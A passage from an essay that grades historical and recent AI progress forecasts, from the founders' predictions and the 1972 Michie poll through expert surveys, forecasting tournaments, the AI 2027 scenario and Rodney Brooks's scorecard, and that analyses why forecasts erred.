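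McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* objected that Lighthill had missed the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving in its own right. On chess, McCarthy wrote that if programs did no better by 1978 he would lose £250, his half of the bet with Levy, and be disappointed, "though not extremely surprised". He was clearly less confident by then than in 1968. He refused to set a date for master-level chess because he thought it probably required a way to give programs general patterns of play. He was probably right not to give a date but wrong about the obstacle, since Belle reached master level in 1983 mainly by searching faster.

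McCarthy, one of AI's founders, also criticised his own side. By the early 1970s he thought the famous forecasts were an embarrassment to other researchers. He complained that the inventors of two general problem-solving schemes, the General Problem Solver (a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon) and PLANNER (a programming language from MIT), had published predictions of what computers would do by when. He said it would be "a great relief" to other AI researchers if such inventors were more guarded.

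### The 1972 survey

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He said nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record opinions. Kaj Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists the 63 answers to the question of when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level:

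| Years expected | Date implied | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 1992 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 2022 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | After 2022 | 26 | 41% |

Muehlhauser gives the shares as 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

The most famous forecasts were far from typical of this group. Simon's deadline of 1980 was eight years away at the time of the poll, and only one person in 63 expected human-level machines within ten years. The *Life* quotation attributed to Minsky would have had no more support. The forecast Minsky did make, in 1967, gave a deadline 15 to 30 years after the poll, closest to the 20-year answer that a quarter of the respondents chose. Many people in the field would therefore have disagreed with him, but some would have agreed.

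The median answer, 50 years, was very good. If the best models of 2026 count as human-level, the event took 54 years, a ratio of 1.08. On the strict reading, the ratio is at least 1.08. But the question seems to have offered only five answers, and Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that people who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. For them, the lenient ratio would be 1.5. Respondents also disagreed widely, and the median's accuracy does not show that the people near it had better reasons.

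The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper explains little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He did not say how the 67 people were chosen, and those working "close to" the field may have known less about it. Most importantly, the answers came 15 years after Simon's speech, when researchers had already seen many projects stall, so the poll cannot show what the same people believed in 1957. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, also described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought, so the respondents' caution was not unusual by then.

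Despite these weaknesses, the poll is better evidence of general opinion in the early 1970s than a collection of quotations. Grace counts only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the largest database of AI forecasts. She concludes that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at first but soon reached views much like those of recent decades.

### The 95 predictions

That database was the basis of an influential claim that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Two forecasts were often 50 years apart.

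Many of the forecasts gave similar waiting times for human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) expected it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no difference between expert and non-expert predictions, or between current and failed ones.

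The comparison between current and failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it allowed less than 22 years, so most failed forecasts had to be short-range. Their resemblance to current ones may partly reflect this cutoff. The paper found good evidence against another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

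The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry appeared 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong had probably misread this column.

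An AI researcher who relied on a calculation could therefore be classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert. Moravec, Good, Kurzweil, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. This overlap made the groups more likely to agree. The comparison therefore never tested whether experts are good forecasters, and the error does not show that they are. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in 2014, two years before Grace published the correction.

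Armstrong then compared forecasts by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The preference for 10 to 25 years still appears in this comparison, but it is much stronger among people working on general intelligence than among other AI researchers. Those working on general intelligence could have known more, or people who expect it soon could be more likely to try to build it. The groups are small, so either explanation needs better evidence.

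AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions. Its editors removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, entries that were not about general AI, and surveys that the original had counted as single predictions. The 1972 poll had apparently appeared twice under different names, so the answers of 63 people were counted as two predictions.

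In the cleaned set, predicted waits were similar in forecasts from before and after 2000 and had almost no connection with age. But all six forecasts from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. So the early optimism was probably real among people who published dates.

People who published dates were also more optimistic than people who answered surveys. AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements from similar groups and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade further out. Selection bias would produce this gap if people with exciting forecasts were more likely to announce them. The gap was wider in the early years, when all six published forecasts were under 30 years and the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years.

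## How accurate recent expert AI forecasts have been

Since 2016, progress in mathematics and language has mostly come sooner than experts predicted, but their predictions about robots have been too early, as the founders' predictions nearly always were. The recent forecasts are easier to grade than the founders' because researchers now ask hundreds of people the same questions and record the answers before anyone knows the outcome.

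### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

In 2016 Grace emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About one in five, 352 people, replied with dates for 32 milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later. The dates he lists show eight late ones, but three were late by a year or less. The experts correctly predicted the exact years in which a program would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker (2019) and one would write a good high-school history essay (2023).

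Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, points out that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the 2016 group expected, while language and programming advanced faster. The larger misses fit this pattern. Programs could write simple sorting algorithms in Python in 2021, five years earlier than the group expected. As of 2023, no robot could fold laundry as well as the people who do it best, although the experts had expected one to do so in about 2021.

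Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and about 740 people answered. The experts did much worse than in the earlier survey. By 2023, machines had reached nine of the milestones, all ahead of the experts' median dates. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

Alexander adds that none of the milestones came late, but none could have, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. The 10% dates are a fairer test. If they had been accurate, about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived that early, but eight did. Some of the eight had happened before the survey. The experts expected the poker milestone in 2027, though a program called Pluribus had reached it in 2019. They may have assumed that the question meant something harder because the task had already been done. That wouldn't explain their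 forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and give much the same one whenever someone asks. If an event happens in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will be off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is about halfway between a fixed date, which would not have moved, and a fixed wait, which would have moved the date six years.

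In mathematics, by contrast, the experts moved their forecasts earlier, but they were still too late. In 2016 they expected machines to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they changed that to 2037. The theorem that Claude found in August 2026 meets that description. They had also expected machines to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90.

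| Survey forecast | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-journal theorems (2016) | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | −2.32 |
| Top-journal theorems (2022) | 15 | 4 | 0.27 | −1.91 |
| Matching the best at the Putnam (2016) | 35 | 9 | 0.26 | −1.96 |
| Simple algorithms in Python (2016) | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| High-school history essay (2016) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Folding laundry like the best people (2016) | 5.5 | At least 7 | At least 1.3 | At least 0.35 |
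| Beating the best people at Angry Birds (2016) | 4 | At least 7 | At least 1.75 | At least 0.81 |

The last two rows use Alexander's 2023 grading. The experts' 2016 forecast for theorems was too late by a factor of five, while Simon's 1957 forecast was too early by a factor of 3.9 to 6.9.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from a wider range of venues. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and would download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Coding agents could probably do both by 2026. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but they do not seem to have appeared.

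### Forecasting tournaments

Most of the researchers Grace surveyed had no practice at forecasting. Forecasting tournaments attract people who have practice, and often pay them for accuracy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to those with good records. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

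The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though chance could explain that. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, the forecasts taken together showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. The site's combined forecast scored 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the score for spreading the probability evenly over every possible answer. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17.

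Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

Benchmark results surprised other skilled forecasters even more. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on Hypermind, another forecasting site. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a collection from high-school competitions. The forecasters predicted about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than they did. His next forecasts, for July 2023, were close to the actual results.

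The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a larger test. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had an answer. They gave these probabilities to what happened in AI:

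| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, but the specialists were much less wrong. On the Olympiad, the specialists gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Brier scores would make this gap look small (0.84 against 0.95) because they penalize all confident mistakes almost equally.

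The specialists' advantage on AI may have come from enthusiasm for their own field as much as from knowledge. Climate specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

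Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, for which such rules work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

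The institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Of these experts, 63 were computer scientists, and most of the rest worked in industry, economics or policy research. *Wave 2* also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

One question asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, or would substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the figure for 2030 as 20%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Alpöge and Claude proved it about 14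 months after the survey. If the 20% is spread evenly over the 5.3 years to the end of 2030, the chance of success within the first 1.2 years is:

1 − 0.8^(1.2 / 5.3) = 0.05

The median expert therefore gave this event odds of roughly one in twenty. One such surprise proves little, since one in twenty events given those odds should happen. But experts made the same kind of error about the Olympiad and the Putnam.

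The panel also underestimated progress in programming. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. This length is called the model's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. When the survey began, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The longest published time horizon had risen by 84% of the expected gain in under three weeks, though Anthropic had built Mythos before METR published the result.

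### Forecasts for 2025

The most detailed comparison for a single year comes from Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed forecasts from 421 people. Most of them heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media. They were unusually confident about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table's last column divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a figure above 100% means forecasters underestimated the gain.

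| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

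These forecasts are far better than the ones Steinhardt collected in 2021, but the forecasters had some help. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and during that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered afterwards had to predict a much smaller gain.

Respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was closer to $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important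 problem, and about 0.6% did.

Forecasts of OpenAI's own danger ratings for its models were also mixed. The forecasters thought the ratings for hacking and for acting independently would probably rise, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did too. A similar question about persuasion couldn't be graded because OpenAI removed that category in April.

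Cotra finished third of the 421 respondents. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has graded it every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they fail only if the event happens before then. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

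Brooks's record is strongest on physical machines. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025 or fifty before 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that, by the middle of 2026, no robot could reliably help an elderly person into bed, wash them or take them to the toilet. He had predicted that a robot able to do several such jobs would not arrive before 2028, and he now expects it much later.

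He did not foresee language models. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people in AI would agree on the "next big thing" after deep learning, and he counts language models as that thing. The year 2023 fits, but language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so his claim to have been right depends on a generous reading of the prediction.

Brooks also grades his own predictions, which affects the result most for driverless taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks leaves the prediction open because remote staff can still guide the cars when the software can't handle a situation. If cars with this help count as driverless, the prediction has failed, with a ratio of at most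 6.5/14, or 0.46.

A forecaster can do well with negative predictions by betting against whatever is fashionable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That is a good score, but a fair comparison would require knowing how likely other people thought those outcomes were.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

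In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group included many numbers so that people could check the scenario, and three of its own gradings show how much a verdict can change within a year.

The first, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Pace here is the predicted time divided by the actual time, which is the inverse of the timing ratio, so a pace of 65% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5.

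The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The result also depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep those from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

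In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to 70–90%, or a timing ratio of 1.1 to 1.4, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the most important part of the scenario was happening ahead of schedule. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

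The new estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group overestimated benchmark scores in 2025 and then underestimated how soon AI would speed up research, so enthusiasm does not explain all of its errors.

People outside the group have reached similar conclusions. In April 2026 the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the group's models before publication and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive than the group forecast. A year later it found many of the scenario's details uncomfortably close to events.

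### Claims by laboratory leaders and other individuals

Well-known individuals have usually expected AI advances sooner than they came. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and marked four of them as missed. The fifth, a forecast of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, was correct.

The four misses are not equally clear:

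- **Geoffrey Hinton**, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and still did in 2026. He had added that it might take ten years.
- **Elon Musk** expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. On the strict reading of human-level AI, this was wrong.
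- **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic put the share in its own production codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, so even there 90% may have taken more than twice as long as he predicted.
- **Sam Altman**, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year. Companies did start to use coding agents widely in 2025. The word "may" makes this a hedged prediction.

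Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made detailed AI forecasts in 2024. According to *How did Leopold do?*, his clearest miss was predicting that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. The best figure that spring was $60 billion.

These claims cannot give a typical rate of error, because the website selects what it calls the loudest predictions.

### How wording changed the answers

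The largest known effect of question wording is on forecasts of human-level AI. In 2016, Grace asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2061. She asked others when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2138.

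The second answer should not be later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 77-year gap therefore cannot reflect a real difference in difficulty. Researchers who were asked the second question had just been thinking about particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem further away. A gap remained in 2023, when the answers to the two questions were 2047 and 2116.

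Asking for a forecast in a different form also affects the answers. In 2016, some researchers were asked for the year when a certain image-recognition milestone would have a 50% chance of having been reached, and they chose 2020. Others were asked how likely it was to happen by 2026, and they also said 50%. For this reason, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparison with a 2019 survey by other researchers, who had reworded many of the questions.

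LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing a description is not the probability that it will come true. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed its wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

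### Errors by kind

| Kind of forecast | Too late | About right | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 2021 contest, Metaculus, 2022 tournament | Most of the 2025 survey | *AI 2027* on SWE-bench |
| Mathematics | 2016 and 2022 surveys, 2022 tournament, LEAP | FrontierMath in 2025 | None |
| Code | Python in 2016, LEAP on time horizons | RE-Bench in 2025 | Amodei |
| Robots and driving | Brooks on taxis, lenient reading | Brooks on elderly care | Laundry in 2016 |
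| Adoption and economic effect | Revenue in the 2025 survey | *AI 2027* on OpenAI's revenue | Hinton, Aschenbrenner, public concern |

Forecasters have erred most consistently on mathematics, where four groups made the same error over nine years. Forecasters now predict benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, partly because they have more past scores to extrapolate from and partly because they no longer assume that hard tests will stay hard for long.

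Forecasters who treated every economic outcome as a consequence of better models were too late on revenue and too early on slower changes, such as AI replacing radiologists or getting the public's attention. Revenue depends on how much customers will pay, and it grew 4.8 times in 2025. The slower changes also depend on regulations, habits and what else is in the news.

Forecasts about robots are harder to grade because few people have made precise ones. The 2016 survey and Brooks's predictions both suggest that automating physical work takes longer than experts expect. But Brooks mostly predicted that things would happen no earlier than a given date, and the survey's evidence comes from a single question about laundry.

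### Short horizons and unfinished questions

Most of these scores come from forecasts of three years or less, while the founders usually looked ten to fifty years ahead. Skill over one year may not carry over to twenty. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives one reason, using the example of a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until the disaster happens, which takes about fifty years on average, a forecaster who says 0% every year will score better than one who correctly says 2%. Short tournaments can therefore reward people for expecting little change.

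The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection in its 2022 tournament between the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts and their long-range opinions. The most accurate quarter of participants had much the same views on the dangers of AI by 2100 as the least accurate quarter.

Partly finished sets of questions can also make forecasters look too pessimistic about AI, because a milestone that arrives early can be graded as soon as it happens, while a late one can't be graded as late until its forecast date has passed. Of the 172 tournament questions, 134 were still open in 2025, and the surveys show the same effect. The effect cannot explain the benchmark results, because forecasters predicted a score on a fixed date for those questions.

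Organisers also prefer tasks with clear scores. RE-Bench has seven tasks that give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once. Accurate forecasts of RE-Bench scores are therefore weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will do real AI research.

Forecasts of human-level AI are the hardest to grade. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions in use, and of the dated claims above, only Musk's has reached its date. The 2022 tournament avoided choosing a definition by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, so the answer will depend on his judgement. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and specialists 9%.

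## What the old errors imply for a forecast made today

The founders typically missed by a factor of at least 2.2. Multiplying the time until each newly predicted AI date by 2.2 would correct for this only if whatever made the founders early still affects forecasters now. Critics, historians and the founders themselves have suggested seven causes. Most of them fit Simon well and Turing badly, and one now leads experts to predict some abilities later than they arrive.

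### Mistakes about the problem

Dreyfus compared the first-step fallacy to climbing a tree to reach the moon. According to a 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes, researchers usually failed at the next step because the number of combinations a program had to consider grew so quickly that the program became impractical to run.

Simon's record is the clearest example of this mistake. In 1957, programs could prove textbook theorems and play rudimentary chess, and from this he predicted that a program would prove an important new theorem and another would become world chess champion. McCarthy and Minsky reasoned in much the same way at Dartmouth. Wiener did so about factories when he treated a drill that finds spots of paint as evidence that engineers had solved the problem of artificial senses. Turing mostly avoided the mistake, because he predicted that machines would pass the unrestricted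 test about half a century after the five-minute one. Moravec also avoided it, but he still predicted robots too early.

Benchmarks are today's simplified problems, and how far success on them carries over depends on the field. In mathematics, it did carry over to new results. The writer Benjamin Todd graded his own forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He admits that he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and he had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard by December 2027. By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems.

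Research as a whole looks different so far. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

People also judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it feels to do. In a recorded talk, McCarthy said that AI is about getting machines to do things that are "really on the surface of our minds", but that people are poor at observing their own thinking. He said that if AI takes 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be explaining why nobody thought of it sooner. Leibniz, for example, invented binary numbers but missed propositional logic, which Boole developed 150 years later, and Boole missed predicate logic.

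Underestimating how hard perception and physical work are for machines explains less about the wrong dates than one might expect. Simon knew in 1960 that rough physical work would be hard to automate, but his dates were still the worst of the six. Moravec made this difficulty famous, and his dates were also too early. The mistake better fits Minsky's laboratory, where Papert planned to have a program naming everyday objects by the end of a summer.

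Engineers no longer have to describe their own thinking before a machine can imitate it, because neural networks learn from examples. But forecasters still seem to judge difficulty by how hard a task feels, and this now makes their dates too late for tasks that people find hard. Todd reports a December 2024 survey, since published, of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years after the survey, which gives a timing ratio of about 0.06 if a proof found with human guidance counts. The researchers probably chose such a late date because proving theorems is among the hardest kinds of thinking for people.

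The third mistake about the problem was neglecting computing power. Turing thought computers were already fast enough, and the Dartmouth proposers thought the main obstacle was programming. But Turing's dates were among the most accurate of any founder's, so overlooking speed did not always lead to a bad forecast. Paying attention to hardware did not guarantee a good one either, since Moravec was roughly right about the price of computing but predicted robots too early.

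Few forecasters neglect computing power now. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, took it seriously early on. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg says that he formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use them. He also expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

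In 2011 Legg turned this into a forecast of human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or single most likely year, of 2025. He used a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided and allows for long delays. The median of such a distribution follows from the other two figures, here 17 and 14 years after 2011:

median wait = (17 × 17 × 14)^(1/3) = 15.9 years

Legg thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by about 2027. On the lenient reading, it took 15 years to arrive, which is 0.94 times as long as he forecast. On the strict reading, his forecast is not yet due. None of the founders did as well on this question, but people quote Legg's forecast partly because it looks so good.

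### Pressures on the forecaster

People often predict how long their own projects will take by imagining the steps going well and ignoring how long similar projects took, a mistake the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the "planning fallacy." Simon was predicting work that he and his colleagues were doing, while Turing had no team and no deadline.

If the planning fallacy caused the errors, short forecasts should be worse than long ones, since people make working plans for years rather than for half a century. On the strict readings, the six ten-year predictions in the founders' main score took a median of 5.8 times as long as predicted, and the seven longer ones at least 1.8 times. But this difference may be due to Simon, who made four of the six ten-year predictions, rather than to the shorter deadline. The other two, McCarthy's bet with Levy and Moravec's vacuum cleaner,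 took on average about 1.9 times as long as predicted.

The heads of AI companies are also forecasting their own projects. Todd finds that they were the only group mostly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and only slightly. A reader who had allowed one to three times as long as they promised, or six to 18 months for something promised in six, would have done well.

Selection skews published predictions toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to join a field and exciting dates are more likely to reach print. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that optimists becoming experts had moved median dates earlier by around two decades, and that the preference for recording short-range predictions had moved them earlier by less than one decade. The six founders' predictions can't be used to test this, because people remember them partly for their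 boldness. The 1972 poll provides a test, and its median of 50 years was much longer than the dates people quote from that period.

Bold statements still attract attention, and AI Forecast Ledger collects only the boldest. But optimism has lately made people in the field more accurate. Superforecasters and the general public, who are less attached to AI, underestimated progress the most.

The need for funding can also encourage exaggeration. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funds were scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Bender traces the habit to the Dartmouth proposal, arguing that it used the term "artificial intelligence" partly to appeal to the foundation being asked for money.

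The founders' records don't fit this explanation well. Simon made his boldest forecasts to an audience of operations researchers. Wiener predicted a disaster and turned down a company that wanted his advice. McCarthy and Minsky relied heavily on government money, but both became more cautious while they still needed it. Fear of losing support can also make researchers cautious. At a 1984 panel that Muehlhauser describes, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would happen if they promised too much.

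The sums are far larger now. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, also runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, published by the Shanghai news site The Paper (2026), reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. An investor who believes that powerful AI is close has more reason to buy shares in such a company. This doesn't show how much anyone exaggerates, and Todd's figures for company leaders suggest that they haven't exaggerated much lately.

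### Vague targets

If a forecaster doesn't define the event, a grader can later apply a harder standard than the forecaster had in mind. The predicted date will then look too early even if the forecaster judged progress correctly.

The founders' median ratio was at least 2.2 on the strict readings and 1.8 on the lenient ones, so generous definitions remove only about a quarter of the error, measured in doublings. The score for Wiener's forecast of automatic control depends entirely on the reading, but the choice hardly affects the score for Simon's chess prediction, which was out by a factor of four or more.

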